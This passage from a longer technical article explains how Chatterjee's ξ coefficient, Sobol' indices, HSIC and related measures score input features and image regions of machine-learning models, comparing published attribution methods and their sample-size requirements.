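| (X₁ + X₂) mod 1, uniform on [0, 1] | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last model, mutual information, the kernel criteria and every other measure of dependence between one input and the output must also be 0, because the two are independent. Neither a better estimator nor more data would change this. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the model ignores the input or that the input affects the output only in combination with others.

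First-order Sobol' indices add up to 1 when inputs don't interact, but the two values of ξ for the sum in the first row add up to 0.6. A total below 1 therefore indicates interaction for first-order Sobol' indices, provided that the list of inputs is complete, but not for ξ. The rank method estimates these Sobol' indices from the runs already made. For the last model they add up to about 0, which clearly indicates that the inputs act jointly. The check works best with few inputs. With 99 inputs and 1,000 runs, each index has an error of about 0.03, and the errors could add up to about 0.3 in the total.

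### Total indices and groups

Analysts usually detect hidden interactions with the total Sobol' index Tᵢ, which is zero only if the other inputs determine the output Y, so that Xᵢ makes no difference. To estimate Tᵢ, the analyst reverses pick-freeze by redrawing Xᵢ and keeping the other inputs fixed. The estimate is half the average squared change in the output, divided by the variance of Y. In the last model, redrawing X₁ alone produces a completely new output, so the index is 1.

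This requires the reruns that the rank method avoids. *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022) describes the common design, which estimates the first-order and total indices together. It uses two independent samples of M input sets each. For each input Xᵢ, it builds another sample by copying the first and replacing the Xᵢ column with the one from the second. The new sample differs from the first only in Xᵢ, which gives the total index, and shares only Xᵢ with the second, which gives the first-order index. With p inputs, the design requires M(p + 2) runs. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) suggests that M can be a few thousand. With 99 inputs and M = 2,000, that is 202,000 runs.

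An analyst who only wants to know whether the model uses an input at all needs far fewer runs. If a deterministic model ignores Xᵢ, redrawing Xᵢ alone never changes the output, so a single changed output proves that the input matters. With 1,000 runs and 99 inputs, each input gets ten trials, which would reveal both inputs of the last model immediately. Ten trials could still miss an input that rarely affects the output. If redrawing an input changes the output in 5% of cases, all ten trials will leave the output unchanged about 60% of the time.

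When the model can't be rerun, because the data are fixed or each run takes too much computation, the remaining option is to score inputs in groups. In the last model, the pair (X₁, X₂) would score high. The multivariate coefficient of Azadkia and Chatterjee can compute these scores from an existing sample. But 99 inputs form 4,851 pairs and 156,849 triples, and the analyst has to allow for testing all of them. Neighbours also get further apart as the groups get larger. Scoring only pairs can still miss inputs that matter, since (X₁ + X₂ + X₃) mod 1 is independent of every pair of its inputs.

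If the model can be rerun, a few large blocks are more practical than many small groups. The analyst could divide the 99 inputs into ten blocks and redraw one block at a time. That takes 11n runs, so 1,000 runs allow a sample of 90 for each block's total index. A block with a total index of zero contains no input that matters. If the index is positive, the analyst has to split the block and run the model again to find which inputs are responsible. Iooss and Lemaître recommend related methods, screening by groups and sequential bifurcation, when there are more inputs than available runs.

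## Scoring the regions of one image by perturbation

Image classifiers commonly take photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all. Perturbation methods usually divide the image into a few dozen regions to avoid scoring every pixel. If all the pixels in a region share one mask value, the region acts as one input and ξₙ can score it.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied ξ to regions of a deep network's input images. The nearest use is in *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024), which concerns the calibration of a neural network's uncertainty and compares ξ with Pearson's coefficient on a test function. The procedure below therefore takes its masks from published methods that score regions with other statistics, and scores the regions with ξ instead. Tests of closely related methods give some idea of how it would perform.

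### The procedure

1. Divide the image into d regions, for example a grid of 8 by 8 squares.
2. Draw a mask, which is a list of d independent random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each region.
3. Alter the image by fading each region towards a fill colour. A pixel in a region with mask value m becomes m × (original value) + (1 − m) × (fill value).
4. Run the model on the altered image and record one number, such as its score for "dog".
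5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are n masks and n outputs.
6. For each region, sort the runs by that region's mask value and compute ξₙ from the ranks of the outputs.
7. Colour each region according to its coefficient and lay the result over the photograph.

The same n runs can be used to score every region. The mask values are independent by construction, as the sensitivity indices require, even though neighbouring parts of a photograph usually resemble each other.

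Each mask alters many regions at once. A simpler method, occlusion, blanks one region at a time and records the change in the output, but it fails when regions are redundant. Suppose a classifier can recognise a cat by either ear, and its score equals the larger of the two ears' mask values. Blanking one ear leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion assigns zero importance to both ears. With random masks, ξ is 0.4 for each ear, because when one ear is dimmed the other is often too faint to keep the score high.

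### Pixels or regions

Altering a single pixel rarely changes a classifier's output much. Paul Novello, Thomas Fel and David Vigouroux add in *Making Sense of Dependence* that changing pixels one at a time would bring out only low-level features, and they use a 7 by 7 grid of regions instead. On an image 224 pixels wide, each region is 32 pixels wide.

Larger regions need fewer runs but give a coarser map. A square that contains half a dog's face and some grass gets a single score for both. Some methods therefore use irregular regions that follow edges in the image, such as those the SLIC algorithm forms by grouping nearby pixels of similar colour. ξₙ works with both squares and irregular regions, since it needs only one mask value per region.

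### Blackening, blurring, noise and inpainting

The fill colour in step 3 is usually black, grey or the average colour of the training images. A region that already has this colour hardly changes when it fades, so if the fill is black, a patch of black fur will score close to zero even if the classifier relies on it. Repeating the analysis with a second fill colour would expose this problem, but it would take another n runs.

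Blurring removes edges and texture but keeps the average colour, so a region whose colour affects the model's output, such as a patch of blue sky, may get a low score. The mask value can set the strength of the blur, so blurring also works with continuous masks.

If the analyst draws a new random noise pattern for every run, the noise becomes another input. Two runs with the same mask then give different outputs, which tends to lower ξ for every region. Using one fixed noise pattern avoids this.

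Inpainting normally means filling a gap with plausible content, often using a second model. The altered images look more natural, but the filling can restore what the mask removed, for example by drawing a new ear where the old one was. In some of the attribution literature, "inpainting" instead means the simple fade in step 3.

With any of these options, the altered pictures can differ greatly from the images the model was trained on, so the scores may apply less well to ordinary photographs.

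### On/off masks and the limit of 0.5

Many methods use on/off masks, which either show or hide each region, usually with equal probability. If the output is continuous, ξ for such a mask can't exceed 0.5.

To see why, we can rank all the outputs and scale the ranks from 0 to 1. The region is visible in half of the runs, so the outputs of those runs take up half of the ranks. These ranks are closest together when they fill one unbroken half of the scale, and two random points in an interval of length 1/2 are 1/6 apart on average. The same holds for the runs in which the region is hidden. The average gap between the ranks of two outputs with the same mask value is therefore at least 1/6, and ξ is at most 1 − 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. It reaches 0.5 only if all outputs with the region visible are higher than all outputs with it hidden, or the reverse.

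If the region is visible with probability q, the same argument gives a maximum of 2q(1 − q). This is largest at q = 0.5 and falls to 0.18 when the mask hides the region in 10% of runs. Masks with k equally likely levels raise the maximum to 1 − 1/k, or 0.75 for four levels, and a continuous mask removes the limit.

The limit can make a dominant region look less important than it is. Suppose a classifier's score is about 0.9 when the dog's face is visible and about 0.1 when it is hidden, and the other regions shift it by no more than 0.001. The first-order Sobol' index of the face is almost 1, but ξ is 0.5 because the small shifts give the scores within each half of the samples different ranks. If the analyst rounds the scores to one decimal place, the output has only two values and ξ rises to 1.

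The order of the regions within a map is affected less, because the same limit applies to all of them. But values from on/off masks are not comparable with values from continuous masks. With only two mask values, ξ also loses one of its main advantages, the ability to detect an output that rises and then falls as a region fades. It can still detect a region that changes only the spread of the outputs.

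### Logit or probability

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, the probability of "dog" is an increasing function of the difference between the two logits. The probability and the difference therefore have the same ranks and give the same ξₙ.

With more classes, the probability of "dog" also depends on the logits of all the others. In a photograph of a dog beside a cat, hiding the cat may barely change the dog's logit but raise its probability considerably. The cat's region then scores low with the logit and high with the probability. The logit is better for finding which regions provide evidence for a dog, and the probability is better for finding why the model ranked "dog" above the other classes.

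If an online service rounds probabilities to two decimal places and the model is very confident, most of the altered images may get exactly 1.00. The formula for ties still gives a coefficient, but the differences between those runs are lost.

ξₙ also hides the size of the effect. An output that varies between 0.9990 and 0.9999 can give the same map as one that varies between 0.1 and 0.9, provided that the ranks agree. First-order Sobol' indices have a similar weakness because they are shares of the variance, however small that variance is. Reporting the range of the outputs beside the map would show readers whether the masks changed the prediction at all.

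### How many runs the coefficient needs

The hardest case is an output to which every region contributes a little. Suppose the output is a sum of d independent contributions of equal variance, one from each region. Each region then has a squared correlation of 1/d with the output. A sum of many small contributions is approximately normal, so the formula for jointly normal variables gives a good approximation to ξ. The mask values are not normal, but this makes almost no difference for effects this weak.

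For 64 regions, the squared correlation is 1/64 and ξ is about 0.0086. The standard deviation of ξₙ under independence is 0.632/√n, so it takes about 48,000 runs for ξ to equal three standard deviations. For Pearson's coefficient, the correlation is 1/8 and the standard deviation is 1/√n, so 576 runs are enough. The table applies the same criterion to other numbers of regions.

| Regions | ξ of each region | Runs needed with ξₙ | Runs needed with Pearson's coefficient |
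|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (4 by 4) | 0.035 | 3,000 | 144 |
| 49 (7 by 7) | 0.011 | 28,000 | 441 |
| 64 (8 by 8) | 0.0086 | 48,000 | 576 |
| 121 (11 by 11) | 0.0046 | 173,000 | 1,089 |
| 784 (28 by 28) | 0.0007 | 7.3 million | 7,056 |

The number of runs needed grows with the square of the number of regions for ξₙ, but only linearly for Pearson's coefficient. Reliable detection would take even more runs, because when the true value equals three standard deviations, the estimate for a given region still falls below that threshold about half the time.

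Real predictions often depend on a few regions, which makes the task much easier. If only 4 of the 64 regions matter, and matter equally, ξ is about 0.14 for each and about 170 runs are enough to meet the criterion. A map from a few hundred runs can therefore show the dominant regions of an image, but a blank area may contain many regions with small effects. For example, with 16 regions and 500 runs, a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level gives a threshold of about 0.077. If all 16 regions contribute equally, each has a ξ of 0.035, and most would fail to reach the threshold.

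On/off masks offer a way to reduce the cost. About half of the runs share each mask value, so their order after sorting is arbitrary. A single random ordering compares each output with one other output from the same half. Averaging ξₙ over all possible orderings compares it with every other output in that half, and this takes no further model runs. For large samples, the average approaches

ξ = 1.5 ∫ (F_on(t) − F_off(t))² dF(t),

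where F_on and F_off are the distribution functions of the output with the region visible and hidden, and F is the distribution function of all outputs together.

Averaging removes most of the noise. Under independence, it lowers the standard deviation from 0.632/√n to about 0.89/n, or from 0.020 to 0.0009 for 1,000 runs. With 64 equal contributors, each one's coefficient now reaches three standard deviations with about 310 runs instead of 48,000. However, the averaged coefficient is not normally distributed, and large values occur by chance more often than under a normal distribution. Reaching a threshold with the same false-positive rate as three standard deviations of a normal distribution takes about 650 runs, close to the number for Pearson's coefficient.

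Masks with a few levels keep most of this gain. With four levels, the standard deviation is about 1.5/n, the maximum of ξ is 0.75, and the analyst can still see an output rise and fall as a region fades. Such masks look like a better design than continuous masks for scoring image regions, although they too are untested on real networks.

### RISE and the effect of the mask settings

RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' method, samples on/off masks on a 7 by 7 grid, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image and randomly shifts them by a few pixels. Each pixel's score is the average of its mask values, weighted by the model's outputs. Ignoring the smoothing and shifting, this ranks the regions by the model's average output when they are visible.

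When regions are masked independently and are all visible equally often, that ranking matches a ranking by Pearson's coefficient in large samples. The figure of 441 runs for 49 regions therefore applies roughly to RISE, which normally uses 4,000 or 8,000 runs. Unlike ξ, RISE distinguishes regions that raise the output from those that lower it, but it misses a region whose effects cancel on average.

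In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested which steps of the RISE procedure matter. They combined different regions, masks, numbers of runs and scoring formulas into more than 300 versions and applied them to 1,000 photographs and three networks, using nearly a billion model runs. To grade a map, they covered the image step by step, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important. The grade is the average class probability in the first case minus that in the second, in percentage points, so higher is better.

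The table gives the average grades for random on/off masks that altered each region with probability 0.5. LIME fits a linear regression of the output on the mask values and uses its coefficients as scores. Kernel SHAP also fits a regression, but weights the runs so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

| Runs per image | RISE | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
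| 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 |

With enough runs, the choice of formula changed the grade by less than two points. The two regressions had low values at 50 runs because a regression on 49 regions has 50 unknowns, so it fits any noise in 50 runs exactly.

Other settings mattered more. Starting with masks that altered very few or almost all of the regions, instead of about half, lowered RISE's grade from 25.6 to 17.8 at the largest number of runs. Replacing the square grid with SLIC regions, while keeping the same type of smoothing, raised RISE's average from 15.8 to 18.0. Spreading the scores smoothly over the pixels, instead of giving every pixel in a region the same score, raised the average from 15.8 to 17.8 with the grid and from 18.0 to 18.8 with SLIC.

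An analyst using ξ could adopt the last two changes without extra runs. Spreading the scores gives each pixel an average of the scores of nearby regions, weighted by how strongly each region's mask alters that pixel. Pihlgren and Främling always used the average colour of the training images as the fill, so their results don't show how much the fill colour matters. Their results also don't show that ξ would do as well as the other formulas. The formulas they tested at the larger numbers of runs all compare average outputs or fit straight lines, so these formulas need far fewer runs than the single-neighbour ξₙ to find weak effects.

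### Total Sobol' indices from masks

Fel, Cadène and colleagues scored regions by their total Sobol' indices in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. They divided each image into an 11 by 11 grid and used continuous masks to fade the regions towards black. They used the common design of two samples plus a set of reruns for each region, which takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs with 32 masks in each sample. The masks came from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the possible values more evenly than independent draws.

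They tested the maps on 2,000 photographs with the Deletion score, which tracks the model's score for the class as pixels are removed, starting with the most important. If a map is faithful, the class score should fall quickly, so a lower Deletion score is better. On the network ResNet50V2, the total indices scored 0.121, compared with 0.127 for RISE and 0.235 for removing pixels at random. Reducing the number of runs to 2,460 left the total indices' score at 0.121, and reducing it to 492 raised the score to 0.151.

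The result most relevant to ξ is a comparison with first-order Sobol' indices, which also consider one region at a time:

| Network | Total indices | First-order indices | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 0.121 | 0.170 | 0.235 |
| VGG16 | 0.109 | 0.147 | 0.168 |
| EfficientNet | 0.104 | 0.129 | 0.124 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.107 | 0.143 | 0.137 |

On two of the four networks, the first-order maps did slightly worse than random removal. Fel and colleagues conclude that an attribution method must account for interactions between regions. If so, ξ would have the same weakness as the first-order maps.

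But sampling error could explain much of the difference. Suppose that all 121 regions contribute equally and additively, without interactions, so that both indices are 1/121, or about 0.008. With 32 pairs of ordinary random masks, the error of the total index is about 0.002, because the masks in each pair differ in only one region and the output changes little. The pairs for the first-order index share only one region and differ in the other 120, so the error is about 0.25, or thirty times the index. Quasi-random masks reduce these errors but are unlikely to remove such a large difference between them. The first-order maps could therefore be poor even for a model without interactions. A fair test would use enough runs to estimate both indices accurately.

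Total indices capture interactions that ξ misses, as in the model (X₁ + X₂) mod 1. But a ξ of 1 means that a region determines the output on its own, while a total index of 1 doesn't.

Neither measure shows whether a region raises or lowers the output. Fel and colleagues also tested a signed version of the total index, which multiplies each region's index by the sign of the drop in the output when that region alone is blacked out. In the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object, the signed version beat the unsigned one in three of four main tests. The photographs in that game often contain several objects, and hiding a competing object can change the output more than hiding the right one. On the Deletion score the signed version was worse, at 0.145 on ResNet50V2. For ξ, an analyst could take the sign from Spearman's coefficient on the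 same runs. This needs no extra runs, but the sign means little for a region where the output both rises and falls.

In a test on film reviews, the quality of the word scores depended heavily on the share of the input that the masks removed. Fel and colleagues removed each word with probability 0.5 and used total indices to score how much each word affected a language model's judgement of the review. With BERT, the total indices had a word-deletion score of 0.662 (lower is better), compared with 0.531 for removing one word at a time. The masks often deleted the few words that decided the judgement. Reducing the probability of removal to 0.05 improved the score to 0.527. The same change would lower the maximum value of ξ from 0.5 to 0.095.

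### Kernel dependence between masks and outputs

The tested method most similar to scoring with ξ is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Novello and colleagues use. It measures the dependence between each mask column and the output from one table of random masks and outputs. For every pair of runs, one kernel measures how similar the mask values are and another measures how similar the outputs are. HSIC is large when runs with similar mask values also tend to have similar outputs. With suitable kernels, it is zero only if the mask value and the output are independent.

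Novello and colleagues used on/off masks on a 7 by 7 grid, with each region visible half the time, and either 764 or 1,536 runs. Their results below are for 1,000 photographs and the network ResNet50. Insertion, the counterpart of Deletion, adds pixels to a blank image, most important first, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 764 runs | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.96 |
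| HSIC, 1,536 runs | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.67 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.43 |
| Total Sobol' indices | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.25 |

HSIC had the best Deletion scores among the black-box methods on all four networks tested, while RISE had the best Insertion scores. The authors suggest that sharp maps score better on Deletion and diffuse maps score better on Insertion. A third test hides random sets of pixels and correlates their scores with the drop in the output. It was too noisy to separate the best methods.

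They also explained the detections of YOLOv4, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them. HSIC took 34 seconds per image, compared with 155 for a version of RISE and 192 for Kernel SHAP. HSIC had the best Insertion score of the three, 0.658, but the worst Deletion score, 0.088. In one picture, the network labelled a zebra as a cat, and the HSIC map highlighted an actual cat in the corner.

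HSIC's results are encouraging for ξ because both measure dependence on one region at a time. With 764 runs, the HSIC maps did better on Deletion than maps from total Sobol' indices, which include interactions. This is another reason to doubt that interactions alone made the first-order maps poor.

The connection is closer for on/off masks. Novello and colleagues give pairs of runs a mask similarity of 1/2 if the region has the same state in both and −1/2 if it does not. If the similarity between two outputs is the smaller of their ranks, scaled from 0 to 1, then ξ is exactly 12 times HSIC in large samples. Averaging ξₙ over all orderings of the ties therefore makes it a kernel measure that compares all pairs of runs in which the region has the same state. This suggests that the averaged coefficient could produce maps as good as HSIC's from a similar number of runs, but the single-neighbour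 version probably couldn't. With 764 runs and 49 regions, the largest single-neighbour ξₙ among regions with no effect would typically be about 0.05.

HSIC values depend on how one chooses to measure similarity and have no natural upper limit, whereas ξ requires no such choice and has a fixed scale. Novello and colleagues measured the similarity of outputs with a bell-shaped function of their difference, and set its width to the median of the output. The highest regional values in four of their example pictures were 40.6, 11.4, 8.2 and 18.8, but you can't tell from these values how close a region comes to determining the output.

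HSIC's advantage is that it can also score pairs of regions. The interaction score of two regions is the HSIC of the pair minus the HSIC of each region alone. This difference isolates the interaction only for certain kernels, including the one for on/off masks. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single region, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. The authors chose this picture for its clear interactions and note that not all images have them.

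Like ξ, HSIC computed for one region at a time misses inputs that affect the output only in combination with others. Novello and colleagues illustrate this with a function of three inputs, two of which have an HSIC of zero although the output depends on both.

### Single pixels and SensX

Some questions require scores for individual pixels. Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study*, compared six sensitivity analysis methods on small, 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a network that classified 99% of the digits correctly, used each method to rank the pixels of each test image, and checked how well the network performed with only some of the pixels.

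The total Sobol' indices and the Morris method gave the best results. The Morris method, the screening method that Iooss and Lemaître applied to the river model, had the highest accuracy when the network was given only the 84 most important pixels, although no method reached 80% with so few.

ξ was not among the six methods, but a relative of it was. This was the delta index, another name for the measure based on total variation, and it did less well. The comparison was probably unequal, however. The study lists 300 samples for the Sobol' indices, 50 for Morris and 1,000 for delta. Total indices for 784 pixels need at least one rerun per pixel, so the 300 can't be the number of model runs. If it is the number of starting masks, the Sobol' indices took at least 300 × 786 = 235,800 runs per image, and Morris took 50 × 785 = 39,250. The delta index needs no reruns, so it probably had only 1,000.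 With as few runs, ξₙ would also have little chance of ranking 784 pixels correctly.

Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal (2026), in *SensX*, adapted the Morris approach to explaining single predictions of deep networks. Their method needs no access to the network's internals or training data, and no reference input such as a black image. Instead, the user sets parameters meant to reflect which changes are reasonable in the application. An earlier preprint, *Sensitivity Based Model Agnostic Scalable Explanations of Deep Learning*, calls such changes "justifiable perturbations".

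In a synthetic test where the relevant features differed from one input to the next, SensX identified the top two features with 95% accuracy. The best version of Kernel SHAP or Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, reached 58%. Aggarwal and colleagues also applied SensX to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of square patches. They scored more than 150,000 features, one for each colour channel of each pixel, which was infeasible with Kernel SHAP. The maps were coherent, but they also showed a systematic bias within the patches, which a grid of 49 regions would be too coarse to show.

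Changing one feature while holding the others fixed can reveal a feature that matters only in combination with others, which ξ may miss completely. But a classical Morris walk through d features takes d + 1 model runs, or about 150,000 for this transformer. ξₙ doesn't need these walks, but with that many features it could detect only the few that have a strong effect on their own.

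## Scoring features across a dataset when inputs are correlated

An analyst can also use Chatterjee's coefficient without altering any inputs. The analyst runs the model on every row of a table of existing cases, such as 5,000 past loan applications, and computes ξₙ between each feature column and the column of predictions. This takes one model run per row, regardless of the number of features, and none if the lender kept the old predictions. Every row is a real case, so the model never processes an unrealistic input.

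The disadvantage is that the analyst no longer controls the inputs. Random masks are independent of each other by design, but in a real table income may rise with age, and debt with income. A feature can then score high because it is correlated with another feature that the model uses.

### The Xi-method and unordered labels

In *Explaining classifiers with measures of statistical association*, Borgonovo, Ghidini and colleagues (2023) turned dataset scoring into a check on classifiers. They score each feature by its association with the true labels, which needs no model, and again by its association with the model's predictions. If the two sets of scores are very different for an accurate model, its predictions do not reproduce the associations in the data.

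They call this the Xi-method, using the letter for a whole family of distance-based measures rather than for Chatterjee's ξ specifically. Chatterjee's ξ belongs to that family, apart from a constant factor, and they suggest it for models that predict a number. Their experiments with classifiers use other members of the family, so the results are not evidence about Chatterjee's coefficient.

They avoid ξ for classifiers because it ranks the outputs, and class labels often have no natural order. Their example is a set of pictures of cats, rabbits and tigers. Alphabetical order puts rabbits in the middle, while ordering by the length of the word puts tigers there. Suppose that the three classes are equally common, that only the rabbits have long ears and that only the tigers have stripes. The choice of order then decides which feature gets the higher ξ:

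| Order of the labels | ξ for long ears | ξ for stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, rabbit, tiger | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Cat, tiger, rabbit | 0.625 | 0.25 |

A class at the end of the order scores higher because a single threshold separates it from the other two classes. Only the values 0 and 1 mean the same thing in every order.

The alternatives compare the probability of each label directly. Let p be the overall probability of a label and q its probability at a given value of the feature. Borgonovo and colleagues consider three ways to measure the difference:

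- The 1-norm adds up |p − q| over the labels.
- The 2-norm adds up (p − q)².
- The Kuiper distance is the largest value of p − q minus the smallest.

Each measure, averaged over the values of the feature, is zero only if the feature and the label are independent, and none depends on the order of the labels. With the 1-norm, long ears and stripes both score 8/9. However, the maximum score depends on the class proportions p. A feature that determines the label scores 2(1 − Σp²), which is 1.33 for three equally common classes and 1.8 for ten.

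With only two classes, their order doesn't affect ξ, and ξ equals the 2-norm score divided by its maximum. An analyst who prefers ξ can therefore turn each class into a yes-or-no column and score the columns separately, or use the model's numerical score for one class.

Borgonovo and colleagues estimate their measures by dividing the range of a feature into bins and comparing the label frequencies in each bin with the overall frequencies. With a single bin, every feature scores zero, and with one bin per observation, every feature appears to determine the label. In a simulated test with 10,000 observations, the estimates were stable between 20 and 900 bins.

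### Wine, clothing and sacred texts

Borgonovo and colleagues tried the method on three public datasets, using the 1-norm and ten bins. In the first, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) predicted the quality grade of wines from eleven chemical features with 66% accuracy. Spearman's coefficient between the label scores and the prediction scores was 0.955, and alcohol ranked first in both.

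Permutation importance shuffles one feature's column and measures how much the model's error grows. Its ranking agreed less well with the prediction scores, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.709. It also ranked alcohol first but gave density much lower importance. Alcohol is less dense than water, so density's high prediction score may be partly due to its correlation with alcohol.

The highest possible 1-norm score for a single grade depends on how often the forest predicts that grade. For a yes-or-no label with probability p, the maximum is 4p(1 − p). The forest predicted grade 4 for only 12 of 2,573 wines, so the maximum for that grade is about 0.02. Every feature scored close to zero for grade 4, but these low scores don't show that the features were irrelevant to predicting it.

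The second dataset, Fashion-MNIST, has 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. A neural network classified them with 94% accuracy, and the Spearman coefficient between the two sets of pixel scores was 0.997. The highest scores were around the garments instead of at the exact centre of the picture. For trousers, the most important pixels were in the gap between the legs, and for T-shirts they were where a long sleeve would be. Each map summarises thousands of pictures and does not explain why any single one was classified as it was. Borgonovo and colleagues see it as a major advantage that the method hides no pixels, since the colour of a mask can change the result.

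The agreement of 0.997 is less informative than it looks. If a model predicts 94% of the labels correctly, its predictions are so close to the labels that a pixel's two 1-norm scores can differ by at most 0.24, on a scale that reaches 1.8, regardless of which pixels the network uses.

In the third test, a simple word-count classifier assigned excerpts to one of eight sacred texts with 65% accuracy. The Spearman coefficient was 0.923. The most important word for recognising the *Tao Te Ching* was "tao", and for the *Upanishad* it was "brahman". Permutation importance was zero for every word. According to Borgonovo and colleagues, this is because the classifier can do without any one of the roughly 8,300 word columns, and because shuffling a column with so many zeros barely changes it. Association scores can therefore rank features when permutation importance gives them all the same score.

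### The comparison on handwritten digits

Sadeghi and Matwin's comparison on the MNIST digits, which favoured the Morris method and the total Sobol' indices, did not include ξ either. Besides those two and the delta index, it covered three others:

- FAST varies each input at its own frequency and finds how much of the output's variance occurs at that frequency.
- RBD uses one frequency for all inputs but puts the values of each in a different random order.
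- DGSM averages the squared derivative of the output with respect to each input.

Sadeghi and Matwin kept only the most important pixels, reducing the number from 684 to 84 in steps of 100, and did the same with the least important pixels. A good ranking should give high accuracy with the most important pixels and low accuracy with the least important. All the methods did about equally well with the top 684 pixels and differed clearly only with the top 84.

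Their verdict on FAST is unclear. They describe its total index as substantially inconsistent, yet list FAST with Morris and Sobol' among the methods whose maps best mark the important pixels. They judged the maps partly by whether the centre of the image scored high, since the digits are centred. This is a weak criterion, as the clothing maps suggest.

The comparison also provides little evidence about correlated inputs. Neighbouring pixels of real digits are strongly correlated, but most of these methods choose pixel values independently.

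### A feature the model ignores

Suppose a model has two inputs and outputs the first, so that Y = x₁. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. ξ(x₁, Y) is 1, as it should be. But because x₂ also has a correlation of 0.9 with Y, the formula for normal variables gives ξ(x₂, Y) ≈ 0.58, even though the model doesn't use x₂.

More data would not help, because 0.58 is the true value of ξ. A significance test would not help either, because x₂ and the output are dependent. Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge that every measure of association between one feature and the output has this limitation.

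The problem is that association differs from use. A feature is associated with the output if knowing its value helps predict the output, whereas a model uses a feature if changing it while holding the others fixed can change the output.

When inputs are correlated, ξ can rank a feature the model ignores above features it uses. In *Introducing δ-XAI*, De Carlo, Parimbelli and colleagues (2024) tested a linear model, 100x₁ + 50x₂ + 50x₃, with a fourth variable, x₄, that the model did not use but that had a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. Their method explains one prediction by setting a feature to that case's value in every row, rerunning the model and comparing the new outputs with the original ones. Changing x₄ had no effect on the outputs, so it scored zero. If the other variables are independent, ξ on the same data would be about 0.44 for x₁, 0.43 for x₄ and 0.09 for each of x₂ and x₃.

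Correlation can also hide a feature that the model uses. If Y = x₁ − x₂ and the inputs again have a correlation of 0.9, they mostly cancel, so the correlation with the output is only 0.22 for x₁ and −0.22 for x₂. ξ is 0.028 for both. Using ξ, an analyst would need about 3,200 rows to detect either feature with 80% power, even though these are the model's only inputs.

Sometimes the analyst wants to measure association itself. A lender may leave ethnicity out of a loan model but include postcode, which can be correlated with it. A high ξ between ethnicity and the model's score would show that predictions differ between groups, which matters whether or not the model has access to ethnicity. It would not establish that the model uses ethnicity as an input.

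### Breaking the correlation

The most direct remedy is to shuffle every feature column independently and rerun the model on the new rows. This removes the correlations, so in the example ξ(x₂, Y) falls to 0 while ξ(x₁, Y) stays at 1. One set of n new runs is enough to score all the features.

However, many of the new rows are unrealistic. With a correlation of 0.9, x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 1.34 in only about 0.3% of real rows, but in 34% of the shuffled ones. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, describe this as the main weakness of permutation importance and of the usual Shapley methods. A model's output may be arbitrary far from its training data, and the scores then partly reflect that.

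Conditional shuffling keeps the rows realistic by exchanging values of x₁ only between rows with similar x₂. But if x₂ nearly determines x₁, these exchanges hardly change x₁, so its score shrinks. In a linear model, the score of x₁ approaches β²(1 − ρ²), where β is its coefficient and ρ is its correlation with x₂. At ρ = 0.9, that is 19% of β². An independent third feature with coefficient β/2 would score 25% of β² and outrank x₁.

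Conditional Shapley values estimate the missing features from the known ones, which avoids unrealistic rows, but they can give credit to features that the model ignores. Zhu and Apley give formulas for a global score that averages the squared Shapley values. When Y = x₁ and the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.9, the scores are 0.39 for x₁ and 0.20 for x₂. The two scores converge as the correlation approaches 1.

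### The conditional coefficient and FOCI

Another approach is to ask how much a feature adds once other features are known. Azadkia and Chatterjee extended ξ for this purpose. Let X now stand for the features already known and Z for the one to score. As Chatterjee sets out in his survey, the conditional coefficient is

T(Y, Z | X) = ∫ E[Var(P(Y ≥ t | Z, X) | X)] dμ(t) / ∫ E[Var(1{Y ≥ t} | X)] dμ(t).

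The denominator is the uncertainty about whether Y reaches a threshold t when X is known, averaged over thresholds. The numerator is the part of that uncertainty that knowing Z removes. T is 0 if and only if Y and Z are independent given X, and 1 if and only if X and Z together determine Y. With no features in X and a single feature in Z, T equals ξ.

The estimate needs only the existing table:

1. For each row i, find its nearest neighbour N(i), measuring distance in the features X.
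2. Find its nearest neighbour M(i), measuring distance in X and Z together.
3. Rank the outputs, write Rᵢ for the rank of row i, and compute

Tₙ = Σ [min(Rᵢ, R_M(i)) − min(Rᵢ, R_N(i))] / Σ [Rᵢ − min(Rᵢ, R_N(i))].

If Z helps to predict Y, the neighbour that also has a similar Z tends to have a closer output. The smaller of the two ranks is then higher on average, and Tₙ is positive. The distances depend on the units, so the analyst should put the features on a common scale first.

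For a deterministic model, conditioning on all the other inputs doesn't help rank features. All the inputs together determine the output, so T is 1 for any feature that still matters once the others are known. If the others already determine the output, T is 0/0, which is undefined. Suppose Y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9. Knowing x₁ removes 79% of the uncertainty and x₂ removes the remaining 21%, yet T(Y, x₂ | x₁) is 1, and would still be 1 if the coefficient of x₂ were 0.001.

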